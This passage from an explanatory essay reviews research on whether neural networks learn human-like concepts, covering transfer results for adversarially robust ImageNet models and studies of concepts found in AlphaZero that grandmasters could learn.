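However, carrying over between networks is different from carrying over between tasks. Ilyas's networks all learned to sort the same kinds of picture into the same classes. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues tested transfer to new tasks in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). They trained some networks on ImageNet in the normal way and others to give the right answer even after the worst small change to each picture. The second method discourages a network from using invisible patterns, but it also makes the network less accurate on ImageNet, which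 is a reason to expect worse transfer.

The robust networks usually transferred better than the ordinary ones. With frozen features, they had higher average accuracy on all 12 target tasks. They scored 95.5 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.3 percent for the ordinary networks, and 81.2 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 60.1 percent. On three other tasks, the difference was less than a quarter of a percentage point. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the advantage to 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 points on CIFAR-100, and eliminated it on some tasks.

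Robust networks, which are trained to ignore image changes people can't see, may learn features more like people's, which is one reason to expect them to transfer better. But Salman and colleagues found the largest gains on the CIFAR collections, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide and had to be enlarged to the networks' input size. Enlarged photographs have no fine detail, which puts networks that depend on it at a disadvantage. When the researchers shrank the photographs in other collections to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the effect of robustness became much more similar across collections. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a tolerance for blurry pictures.

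In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the invisible patterns are useful for other kinds of learning. They made one set of pictures containing mostly invisible patterns and another containing mostly robust features, then trained networks on each by several methods. When trained with labels, a network using the invisible patterns reached 64.5 percent of the accuracy it would have had with normal pictures. With two methods that use no labels, networks reached less than 15 percent using the invisible patterns and at least 78 percent using the robust features. Both sets of pictures were made using networks trained with labels, so their origin alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers conclude that the invisible patterns are more like shortcuts that suit one way of training.

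Transfer is thus some evidence for step 4, because features that people can't see seem to transfer less widely than features they can. The evidence isn't strong, because accuracy alone doesn't show which network has the more human features. In Salman's tests, the ordinary networks, which were free to use patterns people can't see, identified cat and dog breeds with 91.9 percent accuracy, compared with 92.1 percent for the robust networks.

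### Human and unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, differs from nearly all these networks because people didn't choose its training data. It learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate, and became stronger than any person.

In a 2021 study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's network for a broad range of human chess concepts and traced when each one appeared during training and in which part of the network. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* quotes their conclusion that the network acquires human knowledge as it trains. Because AlphaZero never saw a human game, it can't have learned these concepts from people. The game itself must make them useful, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. But probes can find only the concepts researchers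 thought to look for, and finding one doesn't show that the network uses it.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and contains nothing irrelevant. To find one, they searched for a direction in the network's activity that met certain conditions, such as distinguishing the positions that lead to a particular plan. They also minimised the sum of the absolute values of the direction's entries, which favours directions that involve few neurons.

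They then kept only the directions that contained something present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and that were teachable, meaning that another network without that knowledge could learn it and do better at a related task. Requiring teachability makes transfer part of the definition of a concept, so the results can't count as independent evidence for step 3, though it is a sensible way to find useful knowledge.

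As a final test, Schut's team turned the remaining directions into chess puzzles and gave them to four of the world's best grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture with a rook to continue attacking on the side of the board near the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side, the only plan that keeps its advantage. After studying AlphaZero's moves in such positions, all four grandmasters became better at finding the moves it would choose. Their comments suggested that they also understood the plans.

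Comparing four players with their own earlier results can't easily show whether they learned specific concepts or got used to AlphaZero's style. The concepts also may not be entirely new. Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break with traditional principles, and suspect that human players decide too quickly which ideas apply to a position.

A concept that people lack but can learn may or may not count as human-like, depending on the standard. By Freiesleben's weak standard, AlphaZero's plan became a human concept as soon as one grandmaster could use and explain it, although nothing in AlphaZero had changed. That is odd, because step 4 is supposed to be a claim about what networks learn. The stricter standard, which requires a network to sort cases much as people do, makes more sense here. AlphaZero and most strong players choose different moves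 in the same position, so by this standard the concept wasn't human-like when the researchers found it, even if a grandmaster could easily learn it.

Whether people can learn a network's concept still matters. In Rule and Piantadosi's terms, a grandmaster already has most of the information needed to grasp AlphaZero's plan and lacks only some well-chosen examples, while a beginner would need years of chess first. Examples would hardly help with the invisible patterns in photographs, because people can't see what the examples have in common. A supervisor could learn a concept like AlphaZero's, name it and use it in instructions. Until then, an instruction in ordinary chess terms, such as "keep up the attack on the king", would not describe what AlphaZero was doing when it moved its queen back.
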